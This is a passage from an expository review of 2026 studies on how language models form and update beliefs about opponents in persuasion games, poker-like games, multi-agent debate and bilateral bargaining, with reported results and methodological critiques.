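A prompt is much cheaper than training. In June 2026, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* tested prompts that state an updating rule, using criminal trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecution wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while the court, played by a language model, wants to reach the right verdict. One of the rules came from the economist David Grether:

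posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

This is Bayes' rule when α and β are both 1. With a β of 1/2, an investor who sees a guarantee raises the probability that the partner is reliable from 0.25 to 0.40, instead of the 0.57 that Bayes' rule gives. With a β of 2, the investor overreacts and raises it to 0.84.

Large models could approximately follow updating rules given in the prompt. After seeing the third of the evidence least favourable to conviction, GPT-5 convicted 22% of defendants when prompted to follow Bayes' rule and 40% when prompted to overreact. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B didn't follow the rules consistently. Prompting for Bayes' rule helped some models, including Llama 3.3 70B, but they remained sensitive to the order of the evidence.

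For small models, training worked better. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward. Answers closer to the posterior that the rule required earned a higher reward. On rules with more extreme settings than those used in training, the average distance from the required posterior fell from 0.237 to 0.175 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.266 to 0.170 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and from 0.280 to 0.232 for Mistral 7B. Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged how strong each piece of evidence was, so part of this gain may come from the small models learning to match its judgements rather than from better updating.

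The prompting experiment doesn't test whether the court can allow for the prosecution's motive to mislead. A program reveals all the evidence in a fixed order, so the court never has to infer what the prosecution has left out. The researchers separately trained models to act as the prosecution. Training with courts that used different updating rules, instead of only Bayesian ones, increased these models' influence on the court's belief by 2.5% to 12%. This result doesn't show that a court can learn to discount what the prosecution says.

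### Keeping the belief outside the model

Another option is to leave the updating to ordinary code and give the language model the result. *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and Goofspiel. For each decision, the system gives the model a recommended near-equilibrium strategy and probabilities for several playing styles the opponent might have. It also reminds the model of considerations it may have overlooked in similar earlier games.

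After each game, code compares the opponent's moves with those typical of each style and updates the probabilities. The whole history gets 85% of the weight, and the last ten games get an extra 15% in case the opponent has changed style. The code keeps every likelihood above zero, so unlike the ideal flight assistant, it can recover from a surprising move.

The table shows average winnings per game against six kinds of opponent.

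| System | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| With equilibrium guide only | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| With belief about style only | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| Full system | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

The full system won 46% more than the model alone in Leduc poker, 128% more in Liar's Dice and 90% more in Goofspiel. Removing the belief about the opponent's style lowered the full system's winnings by 0.97 per game in Goofspiel, but by only 0.13 in Leduc poker and 0.06 in Liar's Dice, where the equilibrium guide mattered more. In Goofspiel, each player sees the other's bid in every round, which makes the opponent's style easier to recognise.

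Even the opponents that bluff do so by fixed habit. Chen and colleagues set a harder test by matching the system against ten other agents, several of which also model their opponents and adapt. It lost overall to only two of them in Liar's Dice and two in Goofspiel, but to five in Leduc poker. In Leduc poker it lost 2.97 per game to the same model with only the equilibrium guide. This may be because a player who departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's supposed style can be exploited in turn, but each pairing lasted only 60 games, so chance may also explain the loss.

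*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) uses a language model instead of code to predict the other side in repeated negotiations. The model plays the opponent, based on a record of their earlier talks. Its predictions reflect the opponent's average past behaviour, as if that behaviour never changed, and when the model is unsure, it tends to predict a response that favours its own side. An opponent who built up a record of concessions and then stopped making them could exploit both tendencies.

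In *Belief-Driven Multi-Agent Collaboration via Approximate Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Social Simulation*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a system in which agents estimate how capable the other agents are and decide whether to cooperate, compete or do some of both. Another language model scores each message, and a formula averages the score with the previous estimate, weighting each by its certainty. If one agent rates another's logic at 0.5 and the other's next message scores 0.9, with equal weights, the new estimate is 0.7.

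With Llama 3.1 8B, the system scored 16.9 out of 100 for citing the right laws in simulated court debates, compared with 14.3 for agents that always cooperate. Without belief updates, the score fell to 10.6, but this drop probably overstates what the beliefs contribute, because the cooperative agents scored higher without having such beliefs. On medical exam questions, the system and the cooperative agents both got about 52% right.

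Despite the paper's title, these updates leave out the central feature of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. The formula treats each score as a noisy measurement of ability, without accounting for how likely a weak or a strong colleague would be to send that score. The hidden type is also a colleague's ability rather than their goals. The system therefore doesn't test whether an agent can detect that a colleague is trying to look more capable than they are.

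### Training on bargaining

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained models to bargain with a counterpart that has private information. The buyer knows the most it can pay and the seller knows the least it can accept, but neither knows the other's limit or whether a deal is possible. They exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds.

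Two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, first learned to imitate negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 had played both sides, then trained against GPT-4.1 with reinforcement learning. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains when they reached a deal. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8B model increased its share from 22% to 41% and also reached more deals.

Most of the other models reached fewer deals after imitation. When the 14B model sold to GPT-4.1, it closed only 49% of possible deals, down from 97%. The highest average share of the gains that trained sellers got in any price range was 68%. Even if the 14B seller had averaged that share in the deals it closed, it would have got 34% of the available gains overall, counting failed talks as zero, compared with 38% before training.

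Training against GPT-4.1 then reversed both effects. The 8B buyer's share fell back to 20%, and the 14B seller reached a deal 99% of the time. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gave an outcome score of zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting a loss, so a model could gain only by agreeing to a deal. Against o3-mini, which it had not trained against, the 8B seller accepted a loss in 6.5% of negotiations where no profitable deal existed, up from 0.25% after imitation alone.

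It isn't clear that any of this training improved the models' inferences about the other side. After imitation training, the buyers got a similar share of the gains on cheap and expensive items, which suggests they had learned to scale their offers to the item's value. A buyer can do that without forming any belief about the seller's limit.

The same problem affects the strongest result from a separate tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five larger models. When selling, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its cost, then made large concessions. It got 88% of the gains when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash but 68% when selling to a copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as a seller discovering how much each buyer will pay. But a seller that made the same concessions to every buyer would also earn more from those who give in early. As in the matches between SAGE and other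 adaptive agents, the counterparts had good reason to mislead, but the researchers measured how well the models did, not whether they correctly accounted for this when updating their beliefs.
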